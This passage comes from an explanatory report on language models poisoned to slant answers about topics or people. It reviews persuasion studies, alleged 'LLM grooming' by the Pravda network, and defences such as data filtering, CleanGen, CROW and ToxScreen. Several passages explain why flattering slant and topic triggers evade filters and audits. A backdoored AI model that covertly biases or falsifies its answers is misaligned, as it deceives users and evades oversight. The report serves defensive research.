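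*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments, with 2,582 people in total, in which an assistant offered biased suggestions for completing sentences. People's stated attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News. Mor Naaman, a Cornell information scientist, told the magazine that few people realise AI is pushing them to think a certain way.

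The assistants may have had more effect than the informational chats because people had to write about the issue and could adopt the biased sentences. This suggests that a backdoor triggered by a topic does more harm when people use the model to draft essays or posts on that topic than when they ask a passing question about it. However, the surveys came right after the writing, so the shifts could have faded later as much as those in the persuasion experiments.

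### False claims that people act on

Opinions about policy are a poor guide to how people respond when a model gives them a wrong fact. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied these responses in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. People in a trial run got only 47 percent right. Participants answered 30 questions, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer.

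Each assistant was always right, always wrong, or right half the time. When participants learned after each conversation whether their final answer was correct, they followed the reliable assistant 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded participants 48 percent of the time and the always-right one 38 percent.

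A backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so it resembles an assistant that is usually right. In one experiment, 24 participants had an assistant that was right in the first four conversations and argued for a false answer in the fifth. It persuaded them more often than chance would explain, even though they received feedback throughout. The group was small, but the result suggests that good behaviour on other questions can make people more willing to accept a false answer when the trigger appears.

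People are also bad at spotting false claims in conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of inaccurate claims made by an AI or human partner had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt that partner had lied. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told some models to argue for the theory and others to argue against it, and allowed them to lie. Belief in the theory rose substantially when the model argued for it and fell substantially when the model argued against it. People who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

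A later correction reversed the increase in belief, but a user of a poisoned model may never get one. The models were also far less effective at promoting conspiracies when instructed to give only accurate information, though they had no planted behaviour competing with that instruction.

These experiments show that people often believe false claims from an AI, but belief is only the first step towards a harm such as taking a wrong dose. None of the experiments measured whether a patient would take that dose, or how often a pharmacist or a package leaflet would prevent it. The participants also had little at stake, since a wrong answer to a physics puzzle does them no harm and believing a conspiracy theory for an hour does little.

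Changes in opinion are also a weak guide to changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but the effects on attitudes and on actions could be uncorrelated. Product advice might change behaviour more, since a user who asks where to eat is already about to act. A backdoor that recommends McDonald's, like AutoBackdoor's, is therefore a more plausible way to change behaviour than one that gives biased answers about a politician.

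### A small shift across many people

Even a 1-point effect could matter to an attacker who reaches a large audience. If two million voters saw slanted answers often enough to shift support for a policy by 1 percentage point, 20,000 of them would answer a survey differently. Some of that shift would fade before an election, and a changed survey answer doesn't always change a vote.

Nobody would notice a shift of this size without looking for it. A simple experiment needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-point change on an evenly split yes-or-no question. Surveying the same people before and after reduces that number, but ordinary opinion polls, with a few thousand respondents and no control group, could not detect the change.

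Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that every campaign and intelligence agency has access to persuasive models, so if the models worked as well in the world as in studies, people should be able to see the results, and they can't. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that turning the ability to persuade into real influence may be harder. The lack of visible results is good evidence against shifts of 10 or 20 points across a whole electorate, but weak evidence against shifts of 1 point.

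### Propaganda that may be meant for AI systems

The best-known suspected attempt to plant content in training data is the Pravda network, a group of websites republishing Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in many languages. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed it in February 2024 and counted more than 190 sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual model, cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The model's developers removed the network's sites from their training data.

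In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The group inferred this intent from the network's behaviour. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, then tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025).

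Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute this figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They say that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, chose obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counted answers that called a claim false together with answers that repeated it. In their own test, they ran 13 prompts several times each on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported the disinformation, and two-thirds of those came from Gemini. About 8 percent of the answers cited a Pravda site, but four used such a site to support a false claim.

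The citations depended on the kind of prompt:

| Prompt | Number of prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's prompts | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims taken from Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a chatbot searching the web finds mostly poor ones. On this account, users would see the disinformation only if they asked something very specific about a neglected subject, which few people do. A University of Technology Sydney article (2025) also expresses scepticism. Its author tried two of NewsGuard's prompts and found that ChatGPT and Copilot called the claims false, but describes the test as anecdotal.

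The audit gives good reason to doubt that a third of ordinary answers on these subjects are contaminated, but it is much weaker evidence against grooming itself. Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to produce Pravda citations across all kinds of prompt, but poisoning should work best where there is little accurate text to compete with it. For example, Yan and colleagues' attack on answers about Biden weakened as they added fair answers about him to the training data. An attacker could therefore choose neglected subjects, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a data void artificially. The audit also used only thirteen prompts on a single day in April 2025, too few to settle how common the problem is.

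Pulse Z cites a count by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, in which the network's output rose from about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 to as many as 23,000. (The estimate of 3.6 million for 2024 works out at nearly 10,000 a day, so the counts don't agree.) All these figures far exceed the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor, but their documents linked a meaningless string to gibberish. Propaganda about a war competes with a lot of other reporting, and developers may filter it out.

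### Poisoned training or a false page found while answering

Neither audit shows what the models learned in training, because many chatbots search the web while answering and add the pages they find to the prompt. A false page can therefore change an answer without changing the model's weights. This effect can begin within hours and ends when the page disappears from the search results, whereas a falsehood in the weights remains until the developer retrains or edits the model. Asking the same questions with web search turned off would help to distinguish the two causes.

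Timing can also help distinguish poisoned training from false claims that AI tools find on the web. On October 20, 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. By November 2, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, AI tools from Google and Microsoft had repeated falsehoods from the video. Thirteen days is very little time for a company to collect new text, train a model on it and release the model, so the tools almost certainly found the claims on the web. This is a documented case of AI products passing on planted falsehoods to the public, but not of poisoned training.

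Lawfare distinguishes deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems from false stories that spread so widely that they end up in search results anyway. Biased text can also enter training data without any attack on AI. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies 118 million state-media articles in a large public collection of web text used for training, where they make up 17.8 percent of the Uyghur data. Governments wrote most of these articles for human readers, but a model trained on them may still learn their slant, and users who write in Uyghur may be more likely to encounter it than those who write in English.

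A planted topic trigger is hard to confirm from a released model's answers, because a model that nobody has knowingly poisoned can still be consistently negative about one person, as Min and colleagues' audit of Llama 3.1 showed. Godey and colleagues' Gaperon models contain planted triggers, but people know about them because the researchers announced them. Outsiders testing a commercial chatbot would usually have neither the training data nor an unpoisoned copy of the model to compare it with.

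## Can such a backdoor be found or removed?

Such a backdoor can sometimes be found or removed, but most defences work better against one that outputs a fixed string than one that biases answers. A developer can filter the training data, a user can check the text as the model writes it or retrain the weights, and an auditor can search the finished model for a trigger. How well each method works against bias depends mainly on whether it relies on repeated wording and whether the defender has a clean model for comparison.

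### Filtering the training data

Yan and colleagues tested a filter against their own attack. Their poisoned answers follow a hidden instruction that is missing from the prompt, so they don't fit the prompt quite as well, and a filter that removes poor answers should remove many of them. They had ChatGPT rate every example in the poisoned Alpaca data and kept only the high-scoring ones, about 9,200 of 52,002. The rating instructions and cut-off came from AlpaGasus, an earlier project that trained Alpaca on fewer but better examples.

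After this filtering, the negative attacks on Biden and OpenAI and the positive attack on OpenAI had little effect compared with a clean model. The filter was less successful against the positive attack on Biden and both attacks on abortion. The table compares the number of the 520 poisoned examples that survived the filter with GPT-4's ratings of the stronger model's slanted answers to the test questions. The stronger model also wrote the answers in the poisoned examples.

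| Attack | Quality of slanted answers (1–10) | Poisoned examples left (approx.) | Poisoning rate after filtering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, negative | 4.7 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Joe Biden, negative | 5.7 | 14 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI, positive | 6.0 | 12 | 0.13 |
| Abortion, negative | 6.7 | 64 | 0.70 |
| Abortion, positive | 6.9 | 83 | 0.90 |
| Joe Biden, positive | 7.2 | 106 | 1.14 |

Better slanted answers were more likely to pass the filter. In the positive Biden attack, 20 percent of the poisoned examples survived, compared with 18 percent of the clean ones, so the poisoning rate rose slightly. The filter detects bad answers, and a hostile reply to a neutral question usually looks like one, while a flattering reply often doesn't.

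Yan and colleagues report that filtering weakened all the attacks, including the positive one on Biden. The number of poisoned examples fell from 520 to about 106, which fits Souly and colleagues' finding that this number matters more than the poisoned share of the data.

The filter also worked on a fixed string, leaving only about 6 of the 520 examples that taught the model to add a planted line to Python code. That line had nothing to do with the request, so it probably made the answers look worse.

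This method discards more than 80 percent of the training data, which a developer may not want to lose. A developer can instead add fair answers on the topic, which also weakened the Biden attack. Yan and colleagues point out that a developer can easily add clean code in the popular programming languages but can't cover every controversial subject. Both methods require access to the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have.

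### Checking the text as the model writes it

The easiest defence at this stage is to ask the model for an unbiased answer. Yan and colleagues added a sentence to each prompt telling the model to answer accurately and avoid bias. This had almost no effect on the slant in Alpaca. In the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, it reduced the share of negative answers about Biden from 29 to 12 percent, still far above the clean model's rate.

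A much stronger method compares the suspect model with a second one. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, start from the observation that a poisoned model gives the attacker's words far higher probabilities than other models do. For each token the suspect model writes, they calculate a suspicion score:

s = P(token | text so far) ÷ P_ref(token | text so far)

P comes from the suspect model and P_ref from the second model, called the reference model. If s is 20 or more, the software replaces the token with one from the reference model, and the suspect model continues from there. To save time, the suspect model generates four tokens at a time and the reference model scores them in a single pass. If one of the four is suspicious, the software also discards the tokens after it.

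Here is how the test would treat some words about Quarrow, the invented island with the white lighthouse. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Case | Suspect model | Reference model | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "green", where the reference knows that the lighthouse is white | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | replaced |
| "green", where the reference knows little about the island | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | kept |
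| "dull", in a slanted description | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | kept |
| "green", where both models learned from the same poisoned data | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.1 | kept |

A score of 20 is possible only if the reference model gives the token a probability of 0.05 or less, because the suspect model's probability can't exceed 1. CleanGen should therefore catch a false claim about a well-known fact more easily than one about an obscure subject.

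Scoring each word separately could in principle miss slant entirely. If the trigger makes each of ten word choices three times as likely, the whole sequence becomes about 59,000 times as likely, but no single word scores above 3.

CleanGen cut the attack's success rate from 35 to 2 percent on a model that Yan and colleagues had poisoned to give slanted answers, and from 20 percent to zero on a model poisoned to favour a consumer brand. It also cut the rate for the planted line of code from 45 percent to zero. It probably works against slant because a slanted answer usually needs a few words that a fair model would hardly ever write at that point. Once the reference model has replaced one of them, the suspect model has to continue from a fairer sentence.

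On prompts without the trigger, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5 percent of tokens and hardly changed the models' scores on MT-bench, a test of open-ended answers. Generating each token took 1.3 times as long on average.

### Why the reference model must come from somewhere else

CleanGen works only if the two models give the attacker's words very different probabilities. If both were trained on the same poisoned data, both give those words high probabilities and the score stays near 1, as in the last row of the table. CleanGen can fail even if the reference model learned the backdoor poorly. For example, if the reference gives "green" a probability of 0.06 after the trigger, the score is at most 17, which is too low for CleanGen to replace the word.

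Li, Xu and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a reference model clean. They report that CleanGen remains effective even when the reference model contains a backdoor, but they require that the same attacker hasn't compromised both it and the model being defended.

That condition is easier to meet for some attacks than for others. If someone poisoned a small fine-tuning set, almost any model trained without that set will do. Poison in public web pages is harder to avoid because several developers may have collected the same pages. CleanGen also needs a reference model that splits text into tokens the same way as the suspect model, and such a model is easiest to find in the same model family. Models in a family often share pretraining data, so a backdoor planted in that data could be present in both the reference and the suspect model.

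### Looking for unusually steady confidence

Another detector, ConfGuard, needs no second model. It looks for a run of tokens to which the model being tested gives abnormally high and steady probabilities. Shen and colleagues measured that each token of a fixed planted sentence usually makes the next one nearly certain, which is why such sentences produce these runs.

A slanted answer should not contain a run of words that the model is nearly certain of, since at most points it is still choosing among several reasonable words. A detector that looks for such runs is therefore suited to planted web addresses and stock sentences, but probably not to bias. It also has to avoid flagging a clean model that recites memorised text, such as a famous poem or a software licence.

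### Retraining the weights

Someone who has the weights can try to remove the backdoor permanently. The simplest way is to fine-tune the model on clean examples, but the results are inconsistent. Two papers report using 100 clean examples on Llama 2 7B with a backdoor that makes the model refuse any prompt containing a made-up word. The backdoor's success rate fell from 94.5 to 70 percent in one paper and rose to 98 percent in the other.

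The paper that reported the rise, by Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, proposes a more targeted kind of fine-tuning. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a vector for every token, called the hidden state. Min and colleagues observed that the hidden states of a clean model change smoothly from one layer to the next. In a backdoored model, they change abruptly in some of the early and middle layers. CROW trains the model to make the changes smooth again. It measures them with a consistency loss:

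consistency loss = average over layers and tokens of [1 − cos(h_l, h_(l−1))]

Here h_l is a token's hidden state after layer l, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so CROW imitates one. For each clean example, it first shifts the input vectors slightly in the direction that increases the consistency loss most. It then adjusts the weights to reduce

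ordinary next-token loss + α × consistency loss on the shifted input

The first part keeps the model able to write, and α sets the strength of the second part. The procedure needs 100 clean examples and took less than four minutes on one graphics processor for models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

Min and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a trigger makes a small difference to the input, which then grows from layer to layer. If each of 32 layers magnified the difference by 10 percent, it would end up 21 times as large. If the layers hardly magnify it, the trigger can't change the output much. The argument makes sense for a trigger that is a single inserted word, but it applies poorly to one that is a topic, because questions about two politicians differ in their whole subject, and the model has to respond to that difference to answer properly.

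On sentiment steering in Llama 2 7B, CROW reduced the average attack success rate across five kinds of trigger from 33 to 0.5 percent, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 10 percent. But all five triggers were fixed words or phrases, and the success rates without a defence match those in BackdoorLLM, where the examples of successful attacks open with a stock insult. The test therefore shows that CROW can remove a link between a fixed phrase and a stock opening, but not that it can remove a subtle slant about a subject.

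A defender can also delete part of the network, hoping the backdoor occupies a small area. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried this on a large set of poisoned models in *ToxScreen*. For backdoors that stop a model refusing harmful requests, removing half of the attention heads or half of the MLP layers (the two main kinds of component) reduced the backdoors' average success rate from about 21 percent to 10 or 7 percent, respectively. The models kept about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

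For sentiment steering, the same treatment reduced the rate from 46 to about 26 percent and MMLU accuracy from 0.58 to 0.44, weakening both the backdoor and the model's general ability. With 90 percent removed, accuracy was no better than guessing, but the measured rate of negative answers rose to between 61 and 81 percent. Some of that rise may be judging error, since a badly damaged model can produce strange text that looks negative.

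### Refusals and bias under the same defences

BackdoorLLM includes the widest comparison of defences. Li and colleagues tested seven on refusal and jailbreaking, but not on sentiment steering. For jailbreaking, the paper's success rates without a defence are identical to its rates for misclassifying film reviews, presumably because of a copying error, so only the refusal results are usable. The table gives the average success rate across five triggers in Llama 2 7B for six of the defences. The seventh, which asked GPT-4 to spot prompts containing a trigger, performed poorly on the refusal task.

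| Defence | Triggered prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 84 |
| Storing the weights at lower precision | 82 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 38 |
| Removing half of the weights | 27 |
| Changing the sampling temperature | 18 |
| CROW | 5 |
| CleanGen | 0.09 as printed, probably 9 |

The CleanGen figure is probably a fraction printed in a column of percentages. The test used 200 prompts, so one trigger's success rate cannot fall between zero and 0.5 percent, yet the five CleanGen results range from 0.03 to 0.13. Li, Xu and colleagues' own paper also reports success rates as fractions. If the figure means 9 percent, CROW removed the refusal backdoor slightly better than CleanGen did, the opposite of the reported ranking.

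Das and colleagues tested both defences on bias, using their five negative attacks on Llama 2 7B. The scores are again mean negativity from 0 to 1, and the clean model scored 0.13. Each cell gives the result for training answers slanted throughout, then for slanted answers that followed an ordinary answer. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU after CROW; the clean model scored 0.46.

| Attack | No defence | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW |
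|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite (word trigger) | 0.21, 0.17 | 0.15, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.40, 0.40 |
| EmbedX (word trigger) | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.19, 0.19 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.38, 0.38 |
| Virtual prompt injection (topic) | 0.37, 0.48 | 0.39, 0.44 | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.40, 0.33 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning (topic) | 0.21, 0.21 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.32, 0.32 |
| Preference training (topic) | 0.29, 0.26 | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.29, 0.29 |

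CleanGen returned scores to about the clean model's level for every attack. On average, CROW barely weakened the strongest attack, virtual prompt injection, but its effect varied widely by topic. When the slanted answers followed ordinary ones, CROW reduced negativity about abortion from 0.49 to 0.21, but negativity about Biden rose from 0.49 to about 0.58 and about OpenAI from 0.50 to 0.54. A user who tested such a model only on abortion would wrongly conclude that CROW had worked.

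A topic trigger alone doesn't explain why CROW failed, because CROW removed the slant that came from ordinary fine-tuning. For example, it cut negativity from 0.58 to 0.10 in a model fine-tuned only on slanted answers about OpenAI. That attack had worked only when the training data contained no clean examples, so the 100 clean examples CROW trains on may have been enough to undo it. Virtual prompt injection worked almost as well with 95 percent clean data, so a few more clean examples would be less likely to weaken it.

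CROW also lowered general ability in every case, to as low as 0.29, which is not far above guessing. Min and colleagues had found no such harm, but they measured helpfulness with MT-bench, and the poisoned Llama 2 model's score on it rose after CROW. Their recipe uses a learning rate five times as high as the one they used to plant their backdoors, which could make a model forget other things too.

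Trying to remove a positive slant can also leave a model more critical than it was originally. After preference training meant to make a model more positive, the average negativity score for answers that were slanted throughout was 0.15. After the CROW defence was applied, the score rose to 0.19, above the clean model's score.

CleanGen's results come from a favourable setup in which the reference model was the original Llama 2, the clean version of the model that Das and colleagues had poisoned. A user who has the clean version could use it instead, unless the poisoned one has some valuable extra skill. Li, Xu and colleagues used a more realistic reference, a less capable model that they fine-tuned on 2,000 public examples, and still reduced the slant to 2 percent. In both cases, the user has to keep two models loaded, which roughly doubles the memory needed.

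### Searching a finished model for a trigger

An auditor may have only the suspect model, without its training data or a clean version. Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen to test what an auditor can do in this situation. It contains about 800 poisoned models based on six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In the test, the auditor can read the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as negative answers, but doesn't know the trigger or whether the model is poisoned.

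In a separate post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues explain why the auditor needs to know the behaviour. Any model has many features that work like backdoors. For instance, starting a prompt with a request to respond in Spanish makes the model switch languages. Without some idea of what counts as harmful, an auditor would find many false alarms.

In the simplest and most successful search, Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

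A real audit would get worse results than these, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would contain a particular single-token trigger only about 19 percent of the time. An auditor could test the whole vocabulary, but could not test every pair of tokens, because there are about 16 billion.

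A high-scoring candidate isn't always a backdoor. In the version of Llama 3.1 8B poisoned to stop refusing, half of the random tokens produced harmful answers at least 53 percent of the time. In one Qwen model poisoned to label dangerous requests as safe, 97 percent of random candidates had the same effect as the trigger. Hughes and colleagues regard such a model as suspicious in itself, because if almost anything breaks it, an auditor has good reason to reject it even without finding the trigger.

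Gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger, but found strings that worked as general jailbreaks. A more elaborate method measures how sharply a candidate token weakens the link between the model's refusals and the weights responsible for them. According to the post, combining this measure with a score for refusal recovered the trigger 42 percent of the time.

Triggers that cover a group of related phrases may be easier to find by chance. Hughes and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B that responded to various ways of referring to Joe Biden. Phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, in up to 97 percent of prompts, although they were not in the poisoned data. An auditor who tested only those phrases would therefore still have noticed something wrong.

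### When the trigger is a person

ToxScreen also includes two tasks similar to giving biased answers. In sentiment steering, a trigger word or phrase makes the model's tone strongly negative on any subject. In entity steering, the model speaks negatively about Elon Musk whenever he comes up, with no added trigger word. The table shows the highest success rate for each model, in percent.

| Task | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 3 4B | OLMo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.3 70B |
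|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment steering | 83 | 85 | 5 | 71 | 75 | 8 |
| Entity steering | 95 | 63 | 92 | 97 | 55 | 100 |

Entity steering worked to some degree on every model, including the two on which sentiment steering failed. But the baseline comes from prompts that don't concern Musk, so the net effect can't be calculated from it.

Hughes and colleagues consider entity steering the stealthiest attack in the benchmark, because it has no planted token to find and an auditor who doesn't suspect the target wouldn't know where to start. A scanner such as BAIT, which looks for a fixed sentence, would probably miss it too.

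The researchers do report one general warning sign. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10 percentage points in poisoned models, while other test scores barely moved. Refusal backdoors lowered it, and both kinds of steering raised it. But the researchers measured these shifts against a matching model fine-tuned without the poison, which their auditor doesn't have. Without that comparison, a slightly higher truthfulness score is unlikely to raise suspicion.

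An auditor could instead test a long list of likely targets. For example, they could ask 20 questions about each of 1,000 public figures and flag anyone about whom the model gives five or more slanted answers. If a backdoor slanted 40 percent of the answers about one of those people, the test would flag that person 95 percent of the time. If a clean model slanted 3 percent of its answers about each person, the chance of any false alarm across the whole list would be only about one in four. The test takes 20,000 questions, which a company could easily afford and a research group could manage.

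Real models aren't equally fair to everybody, though. Clean Alpaca was often negative about Donald Trump and never about Joe Biden, so this test would usually flag Trump even without poisoning. The auditor would get a list of people the model is negative about, without knowing which cases someone had planted. The list would still be useful to a user who only wants balanced answers.
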